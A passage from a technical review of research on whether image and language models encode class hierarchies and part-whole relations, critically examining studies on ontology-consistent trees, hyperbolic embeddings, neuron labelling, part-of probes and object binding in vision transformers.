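| CUB (200) | 75% / 4% | 0.871 / 0.824 | 56% / 25% |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 69% / 63% | 0.775 / 0.795 | 38% / 6% |

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that image encoders tell classes apart better, by 22 percentage points on average, while text encoders give trees that fit human ontologies better. Most of the 22-point gap comes from the CUB birds dataset, where text descriptions nearly failed. On the other three datasets, the average gap is about 7 points. The image vectors also had an advantage because they came from labelled training pictures and the test items were pictures too.

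Text's advantage in consistency averages only 0.015 (standard deviation 0.032), and its sign depends on the data and the ontology. On CIFAR-10, text scores higher against OpenCyc (0.887 to 0.867) and slightly lower against SUMO (0.798 to 0.802). The results on the CUB birds are the clearest reason for caution about the measure. Text vectors that identified only 4% of the pictures still produced trees with a consistency of 0.98 against both SUMO and OpenCyc. General ontologies probably make few distinctions among bird species, so almost any tree of birds would fit them.

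Accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated across all 156 combinations of model, dataset and type of class vector, with coefficients between −0.22 and −0.46 depending on the ontology. The researchers call this a persistent trade-off, but it may largely reflect differences between the datasets and the types of vector, since the pattern doesn't hold between models. The most accurate encoder, the higher-resolution SigLIP, also had the highest average consistency with YAGO and SUMO.

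The last column of the table shows that the tree describes the encoder's classifications well on ten classes but loses most of the accuracy on ImageNet, so it leaves out much of what the encoder uses to tell the classes apart. To make errors less serious, Schwalbe and colleagues stop at a parent class when neither child is close enough to the picture. This often replaces a wrong leaf with a sensible broader class in the extracted tree, but it didn't bring answers significantly closer to the correct class, as measured by distance in SUMO.

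The image and text trees of the same model are also further apart than random trees, with average edit distances between 0.56 and 0.65. This is hard to believe, since the model's two encoders learned to match each other. The trees' lopsided shape may be part of the explanation. The ImageNet trees were on average 51 levels deep, while a balanced binary tree needs only 10 levels for 1,000 classes. Two lopsided trees can require many edits even if most closely related classes are grouped the same way in both.

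Preparing an ontology for comparison also involves choices. Schwalbe and colleagues treat both "subclass of" and "instance of" as parent links. Large ontologies such as YAGO can contain loops, in which a class is its own ancestor, and the researchers remove one link from each loop they find. Which link they remove depends on where the search starts, so the structure of the reference tree is partly arbitrary.

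### Moving the embeddings towards an ontology

Schwalbe and colleagues also try to correct the encoder's groupings without retraining it, unlike methods that train vision models on people's judgements of similarity. For two pictures x and x′ from classes C and C′, they set a target distance

2d(x, x′) + t(C, C′)/Z − 2d(C, C′).

Here d is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the pictures or classes, t is the number of steps between the classes in the desired tree, and Z puts t on a comparable scale. The formula keeps the differences between individual pictures but replaces the distances between classes with those in the tree. The UMAP algorithm searches for positions that fit these targets, and a small neural network learns to move any embedding accordingly.

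They tried this on CIFAR-10 with four encoders, using the closest valid trees from SUMO as targets. The mismatch between the actual and desired distances fell by only 11% to 29%. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points when they classified pictures by the class centroids, and by 17 to 22 points when they used text. CLIP's accuracy with text dropped from 95% to 73%. These are large losses on a ten-class problem for a partial correction, though the researchers describe them as moderate.

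Moving FLAVA's image embeddings towards the tree of its own text embeddings gave the best result, reducing the mismatch by 87%. The new tree matched the target except for the order of its branches. The same procedure slightly increased SigLIP's mismatch.

### Representations designed to be hierarchical

Other models have a hierarchy built into their training. *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?* (Shen, Farhadi and Kusupati, 2023) tested whether two of these match human hierarchies better than ordinary models do. One, MERU, is a version of CLIP that places its embeddings in hyperbolic space. The other is a Matryoshka version of ResNet50, an image classifier. Its embeddings remain usable when cut down to their first few numbers.

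The researchers built HierNet, a set of 12 small datasets from ImageNet, each with 10 or 17 parent classes and two children per parent. The parent "bear", for instance, has the children "sloth bear" and "American black bear". They clustered each model's embeddings into as many groups as there were parents, then into as many as there were children, and compared the groups with the true classes. One of their measures was purity, the share of pictures that belong to the most common class in their cluster.

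MERU and CLIP were almost indistinguishable. The Matryoshka model formed better clusters of child classes once its embeddings had more than 64 numbers, but it had no general advantage for parent classes. It did better at both levels on the four datasets with the most similar classes. One of those datasets treats dogs, wolves and wild dogs as three separate parent classes, so a model that groups dingoes with domestic dogs scores lower even though that grouping is defensible.

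Clustering scores also depend on how a model was trained. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) trained image models on parent classes only and checked whether the child classes formed clusters. The child classes separated much better when the parents were arbitrary collections of unrelated classes than when the parents followed a natural hierarchy. A model can therefore form good clusters of child classes even when its training labels did not follow a taxonomy.

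Two studies from 2026 help to explain MERU's result. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, examined seven released models of three hyperbolic designs, including MERU. How strongly the curvature affects an embedding depends on

u = √c · ρ,

where c is the curvature and ρ measures how far the embedding is from the origin. At u = 0.84 the curvature stretches distances by 10%. The largest value for image embeddings in these models was 0.37, where the stretch is only 2.2%, so the models barely use the curved part of the space.

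The designs also give each general concept a cone that should contain the more specific concepts. Kim and colleagues found that the trained cones were so wide that almost anything fell inside them. Lowering the curvature widens the cones, so a model can satisfy this part of its training objective without learning which concept is more general. The models did have a weak general-to-specific order within the correct branch of a hierarchy, and the main test for such an order could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

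Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, trained four hyperbolic designs and found that removing the step that maps embeddings into hyperbolic space after training changed average classification accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They also trained flat versions with the same objectives. On measures of hierarchical classification in WordNet, the flat versions did better than the hyperbolic ones in 30 of 40 comparisons, worse in 9 and equally well in one. The differences were small and each model was trained only once, so the comparison is best read as a tie.

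These results count against the existing models rather than the idea itself. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the direction of an embedding to match images with text, which leaves distance from the origin free to represent specificity. It reports better hierarchical reasoning than both flat and hyperbolic baselines. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Byrman and colleagues tested this design, so it isn't clear whether the curvature caused the gain.

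### Labelling neurons from a class hierarchy

Researchers have also compared ontologies with individual units inside a network. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, labelled 64 neurons near the output of an image network that recognised ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum (the set P) and those that activated it to at most 20% (the set N). They linked the objects in these pictures to a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. A logic program then searched for the class description that best separated the two sets, scored by

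coverage = (pictures in P that fit + pictures in N that don't fit) / (all pictures in P and N).

High coverage can be misleading when N is much larger than P. With 5 pictures in P and 95 in N, a label that fits no picture would score 0.95. The researchers therefore tested each label on new pictures from a web search. A neuron labeled "crosswalk" activated for 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (89%), but also for 29% of pictures found with other labels.

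A label counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. The procedure produced 19 different confirmed labels, compared with 14 when GPT-4 proposed the labels and 5 with the CLIP-Dissect method. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure on another scene collection and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons.

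The 80% rule doesn't account for how often a neuron responds to everything else. In the second study, the "fence" neuron responded to 99% of fence pictures but also to 78% of the others. Six neurons shared the label "snowy mountain", which almost matches the name of one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognise. Assigning these labels also doesn't test the subclass relation, even though the labels come from a class hierarchy. That would require checking activation implication, for example whether a "bird" neuron also responds to owls.

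### Mapping activations to an ontology

A concept may also be spread over many neurons. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) trained small classifiers, called mapping networks, to predict ontology classes from a network's activations. Mapping networks are probes, and those with hidden layers can pick up information that isn't linearly separable.

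The main networks learned to sort drawings of trains into types with about 99% accuracy. The ontology defines a type B train as either a passenger train or a long freight train. The main network had been given only the label "type B", but mapping networks trained on 800 labelled drawings could recover "long train" and "freight train" from its activations with 97% and 95% accuracy. They could not recover whether a train had an open-roofed car, which was irrelevant to every type. After a search for the most useful activations, the mapping networks needed on average about 5% of their original inputs.

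The researchers then combined the mapping networks' outputs with the ontology's rules. If the activations indicate a long train and a freight train but not a passenger train, a reasoning program concludes that the train is a long freight train and therefore type B. For the three main networks, all the justifications were correct for 86% to 94% of images.

However, the program takes the rule that long freight trains are type B from the ontology and applies it outside the network. de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their justifications need not reflect how the network reaches its answer. One could test whether they do by editing the activations so that the mapping network no longer detects a freight train, then checking whether the main network stops answering "type B".

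### Atoms and sememes

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare learned features with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe concepts using small units of meaning called sememes. Their sparse autoencoder lets a feature fire when its value passes either a positive or a negative threshold. They call these features atoms and judge them by fidelity (how well they reconstruct the activations) and stability (how distinguishable they remain from one another).

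For each sememe, the researchers looked for the atom whose concepts best matched those HowNet assigns to that sememe, and then for the best combination of atoms from different layers. They scored the matches by F1, which combines precision and recall. In two Gemma models and one Llama model, a single atom was enough for only about 1% of sememes. Most needed more than six atoms, and sememes that cover more concepts tended to need more.

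Combinations scored much higher than single atoms, but the search maximised that same score, so they were almost certain to score at least as high. Hu and colleagues found that searching over a wider range of layers didn't raise F1, which is some reassurance. A stricter control would repeat the search for random sets of concepts of the same size. Manual checks also found concepts that fit a sememe but lacked the annotation in HowNet, so some apparent errors are gaps in HowNet.

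A model may have learned the taxonomy even if it takes many atoms to match one class. Most of the gain from combining atoms came from higher recall, which is expected if each atom covers part of a class. If one atom responds to birds, another to fish and a third to insects, together they can cover "animal" without any atom for animals as a whole. A search for a single parent feature would then fail, and only a test of the model's inferences could show whether it treats the three groups as members of one class.

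## Part-of relations in language models

Most of the research described so far concerns the subclass relation. Far fewer studies test whether language models have learned part-of relations, such as that a wheel is part of a car. The most thorough is by Proietti and Lenci, who ran three kinds of test on the same pairs of words.

### An early test with everyday objects

In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) studied how the parts of a single object fit together. They asked crowdworkers to draw diagrams of 100 things, such as an egg, a tree and a flashlight, with labelled arrows between the parts. The labels covered 14 relations, including "part of", "above", "surrounds" and "requires". They then turned the diagrams into 11,720 true or false statements.

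GPT-3 classified 54% of these statements correctly, and Macaw, a smaller question-answering model, 59%. Answering "true" every time would also have scored 59%. Both models did better on "part of" than on spatial relations such as "above" and "behind", which people seldom write down.

The answers also contradicted each other. One model accepted both that an egg's yolk surrounds its shell and that the shell surrounds the yolk. Gu and colleagues checked the models' answers against rules such as "if A surrounds B, then B does not surround A". When a model's answers triggered a rule, GPT-3 broke it in 43% of cases and Macaw in 19%.

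These rates partly reflect how often each model answered "true", which GPT-3 did for 13% of statements and Macaw for 58%. A model that always answers "true" breaks every rule against reversal but never breaks a rule that requires a second statement to be true, such as "if A is above B, then B is below A". Macaw broke 65% of the first kind and 34% of the second, while GPT-3 broke 23% and 71%.

The researchers then gave the answers to a solver, a program that looks for the true and false labels that best fit the model's confidence in each statement while obeying every rule. If a model is 90% confident that the shell surrounds the yolk and 60% confident of the reverse, the solver keeps the first statement and rejects the second. This raised accuracy to 70% for GPT-3 and 79% for Macaw, so the models had more information about the objects than their separate answers showed.

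### The swapped-sentence criterion

Proietti and Lenci took their word pairs from two sources. One was a set of feature norms, for which 725 people listed the properties of 541 familiar things. An answer such as "has a long tail" for "dog" becomes the pair "tail, dog". The norms supplied 998 parts of 424 things. The other was ConceptNet, whose "part of" links supplied 1,026 parts of 576 things. These parts are often more technical than those from the norms.

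By their criterion, a model knows that a wheel is part of a car only if it accepts "the wheel is a part of the car" and rejects the swapped sentence, "the car is a part of the wheel". A model that says yes to everything gets a perfect score on the original sentences and fails every swapped one, so it never meets the criterion. More generally, if a model ignores the sentence and says yes with probability p, it meets the criterion with probability

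p(1 − p),

which is never more than 1/4.

The criterion still allows some shortcuts, because every test pair is a true part-whole pair in one order or the other. A model could pass by outputting "yes" whenever the first thing is smaller than the second, or whenever the first word usually names a part, as "wheel", "handle" and "tail" do. The second shortcut is similar to how Levy and colleagues' classifiers relied on category words. Adding false sentences such as "the tail is a part of the car" would detect both shortcuts.

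### Listing parts and recognising them

The researchers tested GPT-4 and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one of them tuned for chat. They presented each pair both as a question ("Is the wheel a part of the car?") and as a statement to judge true or false. On the ConceptNet pairs, GPT-4 met the criterion for 69% of the questions and 66% of the statements. It did better on the feature norms. The Llama 2 models scored "around or much below chance level", but the researchers don't specify whether chance means 25% or 50%, the chance level for a single question.

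Next, they asked the two chat models to list the parts of objects. GPT-4 produced 11,627 parts for 847 objects, and 97.5% of the roughly 4,000 checked by hand were correct. The Llama 2 chat model produced 4,242, of which 92.9% were correct. Some of the errors were examples of the object instead of parts, such as Hagia Sophia for "temple".

The researchers then tested each model on its own list. GPT-4 met the criterion for 81% of its pairs when they were phrased as questions and 75% when they were phrased as statements, while the Llama 2 chat model failed on most of its pairs. If the manual check was representative, wrong parts in GPT-4's list can explain at most 2.5 of the 19 percentage points it lost on the questions.

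Proietti and Lenci connect this to other evidence that models can generate things they don't understand. Listing parts is also an easier task. Listing the parts of a car only requires producing words that go with cars in the right way, not judging whether a car could be part of a wheel. Some of the disagreements may also be reasonable. For example, the models listed a keyboard drawer as a part of a desk. Some desks have one but most don't, so a model could also reasonably answer no when asked whether the keyboard drawer is a part of the desk.

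### Sentence probabilities

A model may give a poor answer to a question because of how the prompt is worded, so the researchers also compared the probabilities that the Llama 2 models assign to the two sentences. The model passes if

log P("The wheel is a part of the car") > log P("The car is a part of the wheel").

Both versions passed for about 75% of the pairs. For random pairs of objects, such as zebra and table, they preferred one order about half the time, as expected.

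The researchers note that the same models did worse with prompts. But part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because guessing passes this test half the time and meets the criterion for prompts at most a quarter of the time. Comparing probabilities also forces a choice between the two sentences, so a model can't fail by accepting both.

The random pairs are a weak control because neither word is especially likely to name a part. A more informative control would shuffle the real pairs and compare "the wheel is a part of the dog" with "the dog is a part of the wheel". If the models preferred the first sentence as often as with the real pairs, they would be responding to the kind of word that usually comes before "is a part of", whatever follows it.

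### One direction for all parts

The third test looks for a direction in Llama 2's vectors that leads from wholes to parts. If there is one, the step from "car" to "wheel" should be roughly parallel to the step from "bird" to "wing". Park, Choe and Veitch had looked for such directions for 27 concepts, and part-of was the only one for which they reported failure, but they had used just 13 pairs. Proietti and Lenci used 1,742. After whitening the vectors, they computed the difference for each pair i,

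dᵢ = u(partᵢ) − u(wholeᵢ),

and compared it with the average difference of the other n − 1 pairs:

vᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ dⱼ, over all j ≠ i,

scoreᵢ = vᵢ · dᵢ.

Leaving out pair i keeps it from contributing to the direction used to score it. A positive score means the pair points the right way.

Between 69% and 73% of the real pairs had positive scores, depending on the version of Llama 2 and on whether the vectors came from the embedding or the unembedding. Only 10% to 14% scored higher than every random pair, but this is a strict test because a single random pair with an unusually high score can raise the threshold. The random pairs averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, while the real pairs averaged between 7.6 and 10.7.

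However, repeated words make the scores look better than they should. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so that they contain no information about parts at all. Then

(wing − robin) · (wing − owl) = 1,

(wing − robin) · (beak − robin) = 1,

(wing − robin) · (beak − owl) = 0,

(wing − robin) · (wheel − car) = 0.

When "wing, robin" is left out, "wing, owl" and "beak, robin" remain, and these two pairs are enough to give "wing, robin" a positive score. This may also be why the pairs that Llama 2 generated did better, with about 80% pointing the right way. The model listed about six parts per object, compared with two in the original data, so words recurred more often. A fairer test would leave out every pair that shares a word with the one being scored.

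Even a perfect result would show at most that parts lie further along one direction than wholes do. If the step from whole to part were the same vector v every time, "wheel" and "door" would both equal "car" plus v, so their vectors would be identical. With a single direction, each word contributes to the score separately, as in Levy and colleagues' linear classifiers, so "wheel, dog" might score as high as "wheel, car". "Wing" would also need a position that suits it both as a part of a bird and as a whole with feathers.

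### Birds, mammals, buildings and vehicles

Proietti and Lenci then computed a part-of direction for each of four classes, using 39 to 51 pairs per class. The table shows the average score of each class's pairs along each direction, in the unembedding of the Llama 2 chat model.

| Pairs | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
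| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Pairs align strongly with the direction for their own class and hardly at all with the directions for other classes. The researchers conclude that the model encodes parts of birds, parts of vehicles and so on, but no general part-of relation.

"Part of" covers several relations, which is a fair reason not to expect a single general direction, but it doesn't explain why the directions in this table disagree. Wings, legs, roofs and wheels are all components of integral objects in Winston and colleagues' scheme, so their directions should agree if each type of part-of relation had its own direction.

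Repeated words explain the table better. The 51 bird pairs come from only 17 birds, and words such as "wing" and "beak" almost certainly recur among their parts. In the example with perpendicular vectors, "wing, robin" has an average product of 2/3 with the other three bird pairs and 0 with any vehicle pair. Birds and mammals also share some parts, such as tails and legs, which would explain the modest scores of 8 and 9 between them. The same pattern could therefore appear in vectors that contain no information about parts.

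The scores for the four class directions may also be inflated. The paper describes leaving out the scored pair when estimating the general direction, but not when estimating the class directions. If each pair helped define its own direction, even 51 unrelated pairs would have an average score of roughly 13 in a whitened space with Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions. The table is therefore weak evidence for class-specific directions. It is also weak evidence against a general relation, which the model could compute in later layers or store in a form other than a direction.

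### Is the competence only "quasi-semantic"?

Proietti and Lenci conclude that language models have a "quasi-semantic" competence, meaning that the models can produce many correct parts but only partly grasp what follows from one thing being part of another. This describes the Llama 2 models' answers reasonably well. It fits GPT-4 less well, since GPT-4 met a criterion for 66% to 81% of pairs, depending on the data and the wording, while guessing would meet it at most 25% of the time. All three models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about language models in general.

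The study also has no human scores for comparison. People would surely reject "the car is a part of the wheel", but they might not accept every link in ConceptNet. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 people with six models on completing sentences such as "a wall is a part of a ___". It scored the answers against a list built mainly from WordNet. For part-of, is-a and synonymy, people's most common answer was on the list only 54% to 75% of the time. The best models, including two versions of Llama 3, mostly scored less than half as high as people.

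The scores were low partly because the list was incomplete. It didn't include that a professor is part of a university, an answer that people and all six models gave. People also distinguished part-of from is-a less sharply than they distinguished most other relations. A model that scores below 100% on such material may therefore be no worse than a person, although these models did do worse than people.

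The largest omission is transitivity, which Proietti and Lenci set aside because its status is disputed. Antisymmetry alone is a weak test of inference, since a model can satisfy it one pair at a time. Transitivity requires a model to combine two facts, for example to conclude that a carburettor is part of a car because it is part of the engine and the engine is part of the car. Chains like this one are not in dispute. Gu and colleagues included transitivity among their rules, but only for relations such as "inside" and "above".

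### Part-of in the activations

The search for a direction used only the embedding and unembedding tables, but a model that works out the relation from context would do so in the layers between them. Cao and colleagues applied their probe, which multiplies two words' vectors together, to activations from Llama 3.1 8B's final layer. The probe had to identify the relation between two words from different sentences, choosing among six relations and "unrelated". The table shows its scores minus those of a probe trained on random vectors.

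| Relation of second word to first | F1 | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Part | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Parent class | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Child class | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The probe recognised part-of about as well as is-a, but it rarely labelled a part-of pair correctly both before and after the researchers swapped the words. Some of the difference between the two relations may come from the training data, which had about ten times as many pairs of word senses for is-a as for part-of.

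The final layer may also be the wrong layer to test, because it mainly serves to predict the next token. Diera and Scherp found that most of the information about is-a, synonymy and antonymy was in the middle layers, although they didn't test part-of. The best evidence that a model uses a part-of relation still comes from Sakata and colleagues' edits, which changed the country that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to a city. But that relation is between places, and it may have little in common with the relation between a wheel and a car.

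### Tests on models from 2026

The most recent test gives models definitions instead of words. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) uses 3,069 pairs of word senses from WordNet-style databases in five languages, 659 of them part-whole pairs. It excludes any pair with a definition that contains the word it defines, so a model can't just rely on a learned association between words such as "wheel" and "car". The model classifies the second sense as a parent class, a child class, an opposite, a whole or a part of the first, then does the same with the order reversed. An answer counts as correct only if both labels are right.

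The table shows F1 scores for some of the 17 models and for two baselines. One baseline guesses at random, and the other is a small classifier trained on other pairs from the same data.

| Model | Is-a | Part-of | Part-of, after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
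| Small trained classifier | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Random guessing | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Several models handled is-a fairly well, but none beat the small classifier on part-of. Without examples, the 17 models on average labelled only 3% of part-whole pairs correctly in both orders. For another 27%, the two labels were consistent but wrong, and in 59% of these cases the model labelled the whole as a parent class of the part, as if a wheel were a kind of car. A model that made this mistake could still meet Proietti and Lenci's criterion, because it would correctly identify the broader concept.

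This is good evidence that the models confuse the two relations in this format, but the scores probably understate what they know about parts. About 21% of the pairs were part-whole pairs, so "whole" and "part" should each have made up about 11% of the answers. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Luna chose "whole" about 0% of the time and "part" about 2%. It may have been biased against using these labels, whereas the small classifier had learned from the training data how often they apply. Cao and colleagues found no improvement when they described the relations in plain words, but they tested this with a Gemma model that scored zero on part-of in the main test.

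WordNet also defines parts broadly. For example, it lists the dog as a member of the genus *Canis*, and a model that calls this a subclass relation is hardly wrong. The researchers had no human scores. They also switched off reasoning and allowed only a one-digit answer, so the results show what the models do when they have to choose a label immediately. The same models might do much better if they could first work out what each definition describes.

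## Parts and wholes in vision models

A language model can learn from text that cars have wheels, but an image model must infer from pixels which parts are present and which object each belongs to. The tree of parts also varies from image to image. One photograph may show an owl with both wings spread and another two owls with a branch across their feet, yet the network processes both with the same units and connections.

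### Hinton's problem

In 2021, Geoffrey Hinton proposed a design called GLOM for representing a picture as a tree of parts and wholes in a neural network. The tree differs from picture to picture. An ordinary computer program could create a record in memory for each part it found and link it to the record for the whole. A neural network can't add units or rewire itself for every picture, so it has to represent the tree in some other way.

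Hinton had already tried one answer in 2017 with capsule networks. A capsule is a group of neurons that represents one possible part or whole. Each part transforms its vector into a prediction of the whole's vector, called a vote. For example, the position and tilt of a beak indicate where the owl's head should be. If the eye's vote agrees with the beak's, the network assigns both to the same head. With N parts and M wholes, it must weigh N × M possible assignments. Modi and Rawat (2026) argue in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* that these assignments become noisier from layer to layer.

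Instead of making assignments, GLOM gives each location in the image its own column of vectors, one for each level of the tree. Locations on the same part should converge to nearly the same vector at the part level, and locations on the same object should do so at the object level. The table shows this for a picture of an owl on a branch, with letters standing for vectors.

| Location | Part level | Object level |
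|---|---|---|
| Wing tip | a | p |
| Base of the wing | a | p |
| Beak | b | p |
| Bark | c | q |

Hinton called these areas of agreement "islands". The way the islands nest determines the tree, so a new picture changes the vectors but not the connections.

### A version of GLOM for faces

Modi and Rawat built a network along these lines. Its encoder produces a vector for every location at each of five levels. Vectors at the same level then move towards similar neighbours, while two other networks pass information up and down between levels.

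They trained it on CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, using a fixed tree of labels with 11 classes at the finest level and two at the coarsest. For a pixel on the left eyebrow, the five outputs are "left eyebrow", "eyebrows", "upper face", "face" and "face".

The tree is the same for every face, so this task doesn't test the problem Hinton posed. The finest label determines all the broader ones. An ordinary network that sorted pixels into the 11 finest classes could produce the whole path with a lookup table, without representing any hierarchy.

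The network's predictions at different levels are also inconsistent with each other. For one example face, it labelled 91.9% of pixels correctly at the finest level but only 90.0% at the next. Merging classes can remove errors but can't add any, so deriving the second level from the first would have given at least 91.9%. The network therefore labelled the part correctly but the whole incorrectly for at least 1.9% of the pixels.

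Modi and Rawat write that the network generalises to any unseen image, but they leave their quantitative results to a later paper. So far they have demonstrated the method only on faces, which doesn't show that it would work on owls, chairs or street scenes.

They also propose that the vectors for a part and its whole should keep a fixed angle, which they call a canonical lock. In their small simulations, the part vectors ended up at right angles to the whole. They acknowledge that random vectors in many dimensions do the same, and reply that a network could learn any other arrangement. Even if that is true, the right angles aren't informative, for the reasons Golechha and colleagues gave about class vectors.

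### Slots for objects and parts

A different design has undergone testing on everyday photographs. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, start from Slot Attention, in which a fixed number of vectors called slots compete for the patches of an image. Each slot moves towards the average of the patches it wins, and after a few rounds the slots have divided the image into regions. Training rewards slots that allow a decoder to reconstruct the image's features, which here come from a small DINOv2 model. The ordinary version has a single level, and the researchers added a second in two ways:

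- The top-down model finds seven object slots, then divides each object's region into four part slots.
- The bottom-up model finds 32 part slots, then groups them into seven object slots.

They tested both on 2,183 pictures from PACO, a dataset in which people outlined objects and their parts. Each predicted outline is scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true outline divided by the area the two cover together. The table shows results for two thresholds for counting an outline as correct, an IoU of 0.5 and a more lenient 0.25.

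| | Top-down, 0.5 / 0.25 | Bottom-up, 0.5 / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects located | 4.7% / 12.5% | 5.8% / 13.3% |
| Parts located | 2.2% / 10.4% | 1.7% / 10.3% |
| Parts located, with a parent slot that matches some object | 0.7% / 5.6% | 0.6% / 5.7% |
| Correct parent among these | 96% / 92% | 98% / 92% |

At the stricter threshold, the last row covers fewer than 1% of parts, so it is less impressive than it looks. The top-down model also has few opportunities for error there, because it searches for each part inside its parent's region.

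The models also located few objects, so the low figures for parts don't reflect a difficulty with parts alone. The coarse grid of 16 × 16 patches also lowers the scores for small parts. If a square object is 10 patches wide and its predicted outline is one patch too far to the left, the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82. The same error on a square part two patches wide gives 2/6, or 0.33. But even at the lenient threshold, the models missed about 90% of the parts.

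Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest that the training objective doesn't favour the way people would divide an object into parts. A chair, for example, divides into a back, a seat and legs, but also into surfaces and edges.

The slots were still useful for answering questions about pictures. A language model got 48.4% right using slots from both levels of the top-down model, compared with 47.5% using seven ordinary slots. Most of this gain came from having more slots, because 35 ordinary slots gave 48.1%. The ungrouped patches did better than any of the slots, at 49.3%. Good performance on a task therefore doesn't show that a model has found the real parts.

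### Which patches belong together

Ordinary vision transformers have no slots. They cut an image into a grid of patches and compute a vector for each, and any grouping has to appear in how these vectors relate. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Their best probe computes

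σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b),

where x and y are the patches' vectors and σ turns the score into a probability. Like Cao and colleagues' probe for word relations, it multiplies the two vectors together. A linear probe, which only adds a contribution from each patch, did clearly worse, as one would expect from Levy and colleagues' work on word pairs.

A probe that always answered "different" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs. The trained probe reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and 82.9% on CLIP. On MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches, it reached only 76.3%. All these models are transformers, so the grouping seems to depend on what a model learned to do.

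Li and colleagues then used the probe to isolate the component of each vector that carries this signal, and shuffled it among the patches. This lowered another network's accuracy at outlining individual objects from 35% to 28% and raised DINOv2's training loss. DINOv2 may therefore use the signal, but shuffling any large component could have similar effects. The researchers say they have not shown that binding causes the better performance.

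The signal is also mostly local. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability that a probe groups two patches of one object changes with the distance d between them, and fitted the curve

P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c.

The first term shrinks with distance, leaving the floor c. The probe correctly grouped 97.5% of pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6% on the largest. It also wrongly merged two objects of the same class, such as two owls, 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes, such as an owl and a cat. Comparing the vectors directly by cosine similarity gave a gap of only 5 or 6 points, so the objects' similar appearance does not fully explain the probe's errors.

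Singal also paired a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with a patch elsewhere on the mug. The probe grouped them as readily as any two patches of the mug. Even a model with no notion of parts should produce this result, because both patches belong to the same mug. The same-object relation is also symmetric, unlike part-of. To represent parts, a model must also distinguish the handle from the rest of the mug.

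Separating parts appears to be harder than grouping objects. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. According to *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025), patches on the same part are even more similar, but patches on different parts are still very similar, which blurs the boundaries between parts. This may help explain why the slot models, which use DINOv2's features, found so few parts.

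### Whether a wheel on a car matches a wheel on a bus

If a model has a general representation of wheels, its vector for the centre of a car's wheel should make it possible to find the matching point on another vehicle. *SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 4,000 pictures of 100 kinds of animal and object. Given a point in one picture, the model has to find the corresponding point in another. In the easiest version, any wheel on another car counts as correct. The second version requires the same wheel, such as the front left one, and the third requires the same wheel on a related vehicle. The table gives the percentage of points found within a set tolerance.

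| Model | Any part of that type | The same part | The same part, related class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 78.9 | 60.4 | 54.9 |
| DINOv3 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| iBOT | 55.2 | 39.6 | 34.1 |
| DINOv1 | 43.8 | 30.6 | 23.9 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that these models transfer poorly across related classes, but DINOv2 has more trouble telling one wheel from another. Its score falls by 18.5 points when it has to distinguish between wheels. Once the test requires the same wheel, moving from cars to related vehicles lowers the score by only 5.5 points. *Self-Supervised Learning of Semantically Consistent Visual Features via a Simple 3D Prior* (2026) also names repeated parts as a prominent source of errors. So the features for a type of part carry over fairly well, but the models are worse at working out where a part sits within its object.

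A model could do well on this test without representing the part-whole relation. Wheels look alike wherever they are, so a loose wheel might match as well as one on a bus.

### The same pieces in a different order

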